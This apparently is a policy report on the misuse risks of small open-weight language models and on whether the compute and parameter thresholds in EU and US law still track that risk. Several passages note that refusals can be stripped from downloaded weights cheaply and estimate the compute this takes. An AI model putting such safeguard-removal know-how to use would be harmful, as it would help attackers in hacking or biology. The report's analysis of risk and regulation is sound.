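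Other open models have done worse, so open weights alone don't make a model useful to hackers. The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models from Switzerland, describes an evaluation by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which found the models of limited use for attacks and well below other common open models. They also didn't follow required output formats reliably enough for automated attacks.

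Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that XBOW, a company that automates security testing, found that cheaper models can now finish moderately complex hacking tasks in which they tended to get lost six months earlier. Because these models cost so little, users can give them more time or run them repeatedly, and they sometimes outperform the leading models as a result. But claims about "smaller" models need care, because Johnson's examples include GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7, which are cheaper than the very best models but too large for home use.

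### Biology

Open models refuse fewer biology questions than closed ones, but it is less clear how much their answers would help an attacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

The same assessment found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on known flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The two findings are compatible if the model's refusals depend on how a request sounds, as CAISI's results suggest. In any case, anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove the refusals.

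A better test compares people who have a model with people who don't. The Beam report describes a small trial of this kind, which showed no material gain in biology from the model. However, a small trial can miss a real effect. Beam also has 501 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

Some indirect evidence also supports concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Open models have thus reached the general level at which some closed developers began to worry. But general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology,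 and the companies' failure to rule out the risk does not prove that it exists.

### Reported crimes

Security companies report growing criminal interest in running models locally. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* describes people of all skill levels discussing self-hosted open models on crime forums. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted over 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026 and reported that individual criminals were increasingly running automated tools on their own machines.

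In July 2026, the security company ThreatDown found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". Users had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. But people also want such models to write fiction, do security research or avoid needless refusals.

Dawan Africa's *Researchers flag 75percent of open source AI systems for potential criminal use* (2026) describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. They found many self-hosted open models running on internet-connected computers with few or no safeguards, which criminals could take over. The study did not count actual crimes.

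Other reports suggest that criminals still prefer commercial services. Transmit Security, another security company, cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 6.5 times as often as any other model. It also cites Google's finding that some supposedly private criminal models were commercial services under another name. Convenience probably explains this preference, since a hosted model needs no hardware or setup.

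The best documented cases also involve closed models. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. It says open models already speed up expert users' work but can't yet run whole campaigns unaided. Kimi K3's single success on a weakly defended test network came later and only slightly weakens that judgement.

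Clear public cases of criminals using a small open language model on their own computers are hard to find. The closest example in Puri is DeepNude, an image-generating app released in 2019 that used a lightweight model to make fake nude pictures from photographs of real people. Users downloaded it over 95,000 times in the first week. Copies survived after the original disappeared, and Puri links them to continuing sexual extortion.

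Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat. Forum posts and downloads show interest and access, but not how many victims there were or whether the model made any difference.

### Why local use leaves few traces

Companies that host models can find misuse in their own records, as OpenAI did with hackers linked to governments, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records.

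Victims and investigators usually see only the result, such as a fraudulent email, and can't tell from it which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Hosted services can put hidden marks in their output, but Tse and colleagues note that users can leave these out or strip them from an open model. Unless police seize the computer, they may never learn which software the criminal used.

Published cases therefore overrepresent closed models, and counts of local misuse are almost certainly too low, though nobody knows by how much. The lack of traces explains why few cases are documented, but it isn't evidence that many hidden ones exist.

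Tse's team suggests that developers can learn about misuse indirectly by studying abuse of similar hosted models, watching public sites for altered versions of their own models and sharing incident reports. They can also try to build a recognisable fingerprint into the weights, though later changes to the model may remove it. These methods might reveal new kinds of misuse, but they can't measure the total amount.

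### Marginal risk

Even proof that a criminal used an open model would not settle how much harm its release caused. The criminal might have managed just as well with something else. Marginal risk is the additional risk that a release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How much an open model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what people could use instead. If it only repeats facts that are easy to find with a search engine, it adds little for an expert. It may add more for a novice who can't understand the sources or combine them. People could also use closed models, but providers can monitor those, so an equally capable open model still adds some risk.

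Developers often compare a new open model with other open models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and the Beam report does for Beam. This is reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But Bengio and colleagues, like the OpenAI team, worry that small increases in risk can add up. If seven releases in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk nearly doubles, even though every release looks acceptable on its own. Comparing each release with the same fixed baseline would reveal the increase.

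Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed ones. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and outside audits, while one far below them would need only simple checks. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model can fall further behind them and still be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. In April 2026, only one model had ever completed the 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, when it was already well behind the leading models.

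The same framework also covers how well society can cope. Better email filters or faster software fixes reduce the harm a given model can do. Marginal risk can therefore change after release even if the weights don't, and an estimate made on release day may soon be out of date.

### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights point to benefits that closed models can't fully match, and privacy is one of the clearest for small models. A hospital or law firm can process confidential documents on its own computers without sending them to another company. The model also works without an internet connection, and its provider can't change or withdraw it.

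Open models are also useful for research. Some work on how models operate requires direct access to their weights, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without going through the developer, Z.ai.

Open models also let small companies build products without paying for a training run or depending on one supplier, which increases competition. Users can adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. Gomes stresses the models' value to poorer countries, citing research that found public cloud services in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Small models help here because they can run on ordinary servers.

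Network defenders can also use open models to look for flaws in their own software and respond to attacks without sending sensitive data outside their organisation. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly organisations repair the flaws they find, and no source here measures that balance.

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights without offering alternatives would drive use into places that are harder to monitor. Gomes cites smuggling of export-controlled chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned public AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but the evidence is indirect because neither involved a restriction on model weights. Local use is already difficult to monitor, so a restriction might not reduce visibility much.

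Developers can also give vetted researchers early access or offer a hosted version before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability. The delay gave Z.ai and its partners some time to test the model and gave defenders a short warning, but it did not limit what people could do with the model after the release.

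The benefits of privacy, offline use and wider access are greatest for small models, since few people can run the largest ones. Large models pose greater hacking risks. The case for publishing a typical small model is therefore stronger than for a very large one, provided that tests of the small model with its refusals removed don't reveal an unusual danger.

### Which harms need a large model

Small models are most useful for crimes that require a lot of routine work. Writing thousands of messages, translating them and answering victims takes time but little specialist knowledge, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a 7B model may write well enough to do it. Small language models plausibly help with fraud, extortion and disinformation now. Specialised image and audio generators can already produce deepfakes and cloned voices on ordinary hardware.

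A small model can probably speed up parts of a skilled hacker's work. Planning and carrying out a long attack without human help still appears to need a very large model, and only closed models have been shown to do it reliably. There is no good evidence that a small open model gives meaningful help with biological weapons. Small models store fewer obscure facts, and although search can supply some of them, the user would still need practical laboratory skills.

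The boundary will move, but existing trends imply very different dates. Closed models first completed AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026. If Epoch AI's consumer-hardware lag of 6 to 12 months applied to this task, a model on a gaming card could complete it between October 2026 and April 2027. The densing law suggests a later date. A 40B model, about the largest that Epoch expects to fit on a 32 GB card, is one-seventieth the size of Kimi K3. If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months, a model that small would match Kimi K3 in spring 2028.

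Both estimates are crude. The first uses lags on general benchmarks, but AISI found that open models were further behind on the long network attack than on short tasks. The second doesn't account for Kimi K3 using only 104 billion parameters per token, so its total size is probably too high a target. Testing the best models that fit on a gaming card on the same network every few months would give a much better estimate.

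## Legal texts: what the thresholds count and which models they cover

Most laws on general-purpose AI use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, though a few legal texts also refer to parameter count. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its lower threshold covers many overtrained small models, but its upper threshold and the American ones are far above the compute developers use to train these models.

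### The EU threshold for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

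Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. The Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, test models itself and order changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

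A developer can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can't rebut the presumption by pointing to the model's safeguards. This makes sense for open-weight models, since users can remove refusals cheaply. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

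### What counts towards 10²⁵

The total includes more than the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the act's own explanation, which covers work meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines add details that matter for small models:

| Way of improving a small model | Does the compute count? |
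|---|---|
| Training on more text, or on the same text again | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including any data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used for distillation | No |
| Starting from an existing model's weights | Yes, including the compute used to train those weights |
| Longer reasoning or repeated attempts after release | No, because it comes after deployment |

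Suppose a developer uses a 60B model to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains an 8B model on it. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the data takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 8B model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, so generating the data adds 25 times as much compute as the training. If the developer makes the data public, the compute used to generate it no longer counts. The compute used to train the 60B model doesn't count in either case.

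The guidelines therefore treat two ways of shrinking a model differently. Meta made the 1B version of Llama 3.2 by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, so under the guidelines its total would include the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the 8B model. The total for a 1B model that starts from random weights and learns from the 8B model's answers would not include that compute.

Developers may estimate training compute with the 6ND formula for large dense models, or from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training in a 4-bit format does not lower the total.

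### How the Commission can designate smaller models

The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the act, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider:

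- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

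The annex gives no figure for parameters, so it doesn't exclude small models. An overtrained model such as LFM2.5-2.6B can look small by parameter count but large by amount of training data.

The two criteria based on registered users fit hosted services better than open weights, because someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may never register with the developer.

A model that fits on a gaming graphics card would also be difficult to designate on the basis of capability. In Epoch AI's comparison, such models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders on average, and the European Commission expects the capability standard for designation to rise as the leading models improve. Small models could therefore become more dangerous every year without ever meeting it. The Commission might still designate a very widely used small model because of its impact, though the developer could ask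 for a reassessment after six months.

### The 10²³ line and the billion-parameter recital

A much lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. Recital 98 of the act describes models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as having significant generality. Recitals help explain a law but do not create duties.

In its guidelines, the Commission turned this description into a compute figure, because compute combines model size and training data in one number. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. An unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³ FLOP.

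The European Commission based the figure on real models with roughly a billion parameters, but two of its examples show that an overtrained small model can use more compute than a larger one. A model with 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's one billion, exceeds the threshold because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold.

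The figure also depends on heavy overtraining. By the 6ND formula, a 1B model reaches 10²³ FLOP only after training on 16.7 trillion tokens. That is 16,700 tokens per parameter, over 800 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would train a model with about 29 billion parameters.

Developers of models above this threshold must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires tests for dangerous abilities.

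### Limits of the open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the two kinds of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

For a model to qualify, the developer must publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The Llama 3 licence requires such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Muse Glimmer, Inkling 2 Mini and MiniCPM5, has neither restriction.

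A licence can include proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that seriously threaten public safety. These terms give the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks them, but they do not stop the model from running on that person's computer.

### American thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of these models are "large frontier developers" if they also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These companies have to publish an account of how they manage serious risks.

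As amended, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A test like this can cover a small model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

California's legislature recognised that its threshold might miss some risks. It found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

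The clearest American use of parameter count was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model could meet this definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

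The order also set compute thresholds. Until the government wrote more detailed criteria, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The parameter criterion would still have excluded an 8B model from the definition, however dangerous it was.

### Where overtrained models fall

The table applies the current compute thresholds to several models. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

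| Model | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35B | 5.9 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69B | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
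| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | Not published | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Llama 3 8B was trained with about 1/14 of the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 1/140 of that set by the American threshold. The 60B model in the earlier worked example used even less training compute, but of the two, only the 60B model met the size criterion in Biden's order.

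The next table shows how much text a dense model would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP through ordinary training. For comparison, Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of Qwen3's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.69B | 620T | 230,000 | 17 |
| 8B | 208T | 26,000 | 5.8 |
| 30B | 56T | 1,900 | 1.5 |
| 40B | 42T | 1,040 | 1.2 |

A developer would have little reason to train an 8B model up to the threshold. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing its training data from 15 trillion to 208 trillion tokens would lower its loss only from 2.022 to about 2.002. 8B models are therefore likely to keep improving through better data, distillation and other methods that add little to the official total.

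The largest dense models that fit on a gaming card are much closer to the threshold. A 40B model would reach it at 1,040 tokens per parameter, already the median ratio for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Private synthetic data could bring a 40B model to that ratio sooner.

Mixture-of-experts models can train on more tokens before reaching a compute threshold than dense models of the same total size, because only their active parameters count toward training compute. Inkling 2 Mini would need over 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

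### Removing safeguards and the one-third rule

EU law can also make someone who modifies a model responsible for the result. The European Commission generally applies this rule once the modification uses a third of the compute used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights leaves the parameter count unchanged, so a modifier reaches the threshold after using a third as many tokens as the original training.

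For an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is therefore 5 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Removing refusals with a million tokens of fine-tuning, as in the earlier example, takes one five-millionth of that. The chip that does this in two minutes would take 19 years to reach the threshold. Even the long attempt to restore biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used about a six-hundredth of the threshold compute for that model.

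The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. This works for differences in parameter count, but overtraining raises the threshold. An 8B model trained at the Chinchilla ratio uses 160 billion tokens, so a modifier would cross the threshold after training on about 53 billion. If the original model was instead trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier could use 94 times as much text before becoming responsible for the model.

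When a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. Outsiders can't calculate Muse Glimmer's training compute. If the lower threshold applies to it, a modifier would need to train it on about 188 billion tokens to cross that threshold.

The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator. A modification qualifies if it significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that one using less compute qualifies. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most people who fine-tune models, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet it.

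Crossing the threshold would not always bring safety duties either. Someone who crosses it by modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full safety duties. If the modification stays below the threshold, the original developer remains responsible for assessing the model's risks, and the Commission's reasoning implies that this includes risks from foreseeable modifications. For a small model without systemic risk, the act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to assess what happens when its refusals are removed.

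SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is also far more compute than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

### How many models the thresholds cover

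A provision reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. No such list appears to be public yet, so outsiders rely on estimates.

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks used less but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number by December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Many of the estimates are rough. When developers publish too little information, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute.

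The list includes some open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, but they need roughly 180 to 220 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI's closed "mini" models, such as o4-mini, were probably below the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives a central estimate of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306.

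Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models. One company can release several such models, so the number of developers with legal duties would be smaller.

The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP covers many more models. As of May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely above it, of which only 156 met Epoch's criteria for notable models. Epoch counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so these figures exclude the many altered copies that users share.

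### Has the EU changed its threshold?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without fully rewriting the law. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold by early December 2026.

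In earlier answers about the law, the European Commission mentioned adjusting the figure or adding further thresholds as options. Its research centre published six expert reports in October 2025, including one on training compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Raising the figure would remove some large models from the presumption without affecting today's 8B models, which are already far below it. Covering the 8B models through compute alone would require a threshold less than a tenth of the current one, which would also cover much larger models such as Kimi K2.

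## Policy analysis: whether parameter and compute thresholds still track risk

A threshold tracks risk if the models above it are usually more dangerous than those below it. Small models have become more capable for several reasons, which affect parameter and compute thresholds differently.

### How each cause affects each threshold

| Cause | Parameter threshold | Compute threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
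| Overtraining | Fails | Holds | A smaller model reaches the same quality, but training it takes more compute |
| Better data and algorithms | Weaker | Weaker | The same quality takes fewer parameters, less training compute or both |
| Distillation | Weaker | Weaker | The student benefits from the teacher's training, which the student's total leaves out |
| Extra compute at the time of use | Weaker | Weaker | Performance rises after training, when both numbers are already fixed |
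| Mixture-of-experts design | Distorted | Mostly holds | Total parameters grow much faster than the compute for each token |
| Quantization | No change | No change | Both numbers stay the same, but more people can run the model |

Overtraining defeats a parameter threshold because it lets developers reach the same quality with fewer parameters. A compute threshold works better. In the earlier example, the 8B model took 1.7 times as much training compute as a 60B model of about the same quality, so any compute threshold that covers the 60B model also covers the 8B model.

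Training compute doesn't indicate who can run the finished model. With the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would train a 77B model on about 1.55 trillion tokens. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, but the 8B model runs on an ordinary laptop, while the 77B model would be better but need about 42 GB for its weights at 4 bits.

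*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) assumes that developers keep close to the best ratio of parameters to training text, in which case training compute implies the number of parameters. Developers of small models, however, use far more text than that ratio calls for. The paper still seems right to rank training compute above parameter count as an indicator of risk. It rates the correlation with risk as "low to medium" for parameter count and "medium" for training compute, partly because developers can add experts or remove parameters without changing a model's abilities much.

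Estimates of how much training compute distillation saves vary widely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites data in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. It also gives a figure of up to a tenfold reduction, but that figure is based partly on the assumption that a student model one-tenth the size of its teacher needs one-tenth of the compute. This is true only if both train on the same amount of text, and a student that small may not match its teacher.

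Better algorithms have a larger effect over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After about 2.4 years at the slowest rate, or about eight months at the fastest, a training run using as much compute as Llama 3 8B's could produce a model that matches today's 10²⁵ FLOP models. That model might still need more than 8 billion parameters.

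Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, gains usually level off except in mathematics and programming. If this applied to Llama 3 8B, the model could perform like one trained with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On a laptop that generates 50 tokens per second, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would then take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours. Someone with one difficult problem might accept the wait, but the method works best when software can check the answers.

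### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. They would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine most of the precautions.

Training compute suits regulatory thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas benchmark scores come only afterwards. A cloud company could check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Developers would also find it hard to cheat by using less compute, since with the same methods this produces a weaker model. They can more easily make a model do badly on a particular test.

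A high threshold also exempts most developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024, renting chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. Few universities or small companies spend that much on one model. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular platform is harmful.

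How much harm a mistake does depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if developers only have to register their models, covering a harmless one creates some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on releasing models would need much better evidence. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get a closer look.

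### Hooker's objection and the reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If so, nobody has a sound basis for choosing 10²⁵ rather than some other number. Hooker adds that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute, such as using more compute to answer each request.

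Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on the essay to recommend that governments adopt thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in which models governments regulate.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold can be a useful filter even if compute correlates only weakly with risk, provided that regulators follow it with better tests. They also expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give governments time to adjust. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they see this as ordinary progress rather than a way for individual developers to evade the law.

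Heim and Koessler answer the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, since they never use it as the final measure. Their argument is less convincing about timing, because even gradual change can make a threshold useless if governments adjust it more slowly than the technology improves.

Hooker's point about unpredictability can also support a threshold. If nobody knows at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, it makes sense to examine the largest new models before release. The same uncertainty is a reason not to assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

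### What has happened since 2024

Some later developments favour Hooker. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A year later, Heim helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre that recommends counting later training too. Erben, Negele and colleagues put later training at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and say they probably wouldn't have expected this a year earlier. They also acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened.

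Even a threshold that counts every FLOP can miss large gains in capability, because some methods that produce them use little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3B model's score on school mathematics from 45% to 68%. This took about 2% as much compute as the original training. Earlier models needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. However, the smaller models seemed less able to reason across subjects, so the gain may be narrower than it looks.

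Other evidence favours Heim and Koessler. Zhang and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining compute and found that scores on most benchmarks barely rose over time, so more compute still mattered a great deal for those abilities. Scores in competition mathematics kept rising, however, which partly supports Hooker.

Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify training compute, but this advantage remains mostly theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulators still rely on figures reported by developers, and that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model whose benchmark results are unusually good for its reported compute. That could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers who used distillation or better data.

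### New abilities and old ones

Critics often confuse two claims about compute thresholds. The first is that thresholds miss the most capable new models, and the second is that they miss abilities that were new a year or two ago but now take little compute to achieve.

Little evidence supports the first claim. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, argues that the best language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. New dangers should therefore appear in those models first. The hacking tests fit this pattern, since the newest closed models completed AISI's simulated attacks before open models did.

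The claim is hard to check directly because developers often don't publish the training compute of their best models. In those cases Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, but these estimates can't show that compute and ability go together, because the method assumes they do. OpenAI's o4-mini may be a partial exception to the claim. It was a strong reasoning model when it came out in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But OpenAI released it alongside the larger o3, so regulators watching the leading models would have had notice of similar abilities.

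Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the scores that closed models had reached nine to ten months earlier on difficult science questions. Its training compute was probably below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, unless Google generated a large amount of private synthetic data for it. By the 6ND formula, reaching the threshold would have required about 54 trillion training tokens, one and a half times as many as Qwen3 used.

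Whether this is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to decide whether they want to learn from the first models to reach a new level or to cover every model that reaches it. Covering every model would require lowering the threshold each time algorithms improve. The EU's standard, which moves with the most advanced models, is better suited to learning from the first ones.

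Society may have adapted to an ability by the time it becomes cheap, which would reduce the risk. But the falling cost also increases the risk, because more people gain access to the ability and no provider can stop them. A compute threshold doesn't measure how well society has adapted or how many people have access.

### How much time a threshold buys

A threshold that covers the leading models can still provide warning about small ones. Epoch AI's findings suggest that models that run on a gaming graphics card could match a new closed model 6 to 12 months after its release. If tests of the closed model reveal a dangerous ability, small models could have that ability within the same period.

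Regulators could learn even earlier that a large model is coming. Erben and colleagues think developers can tell a few weeks before pretraining that a model will cross the threshold, and pretraining usually takes two to four months. Adding this time to the lag gives roughly 8 to 16 months between the first notice and a comparable model that runs on a gaming card. But the early notice would contain little about the model's abilities, because the developer would not have trained it yet.

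The lag also varies by ability. Li's results suggest that small models will take years to store as many obscure facts as today's large ones, although a search tool could supply some of those facts much sooner. Small models improve quickly at mathematics and programming, so regulators might have less time to prepare for those abilities.

Eight to sixteen months is enough to fix known software flaws, warn likely targets and prepare police or banks for a new kind of fraud, but probably not enough to make major changes to hardware. Ansari's review of hardware controls cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can measure or restrict their own use, and another four years for them to spread widely.

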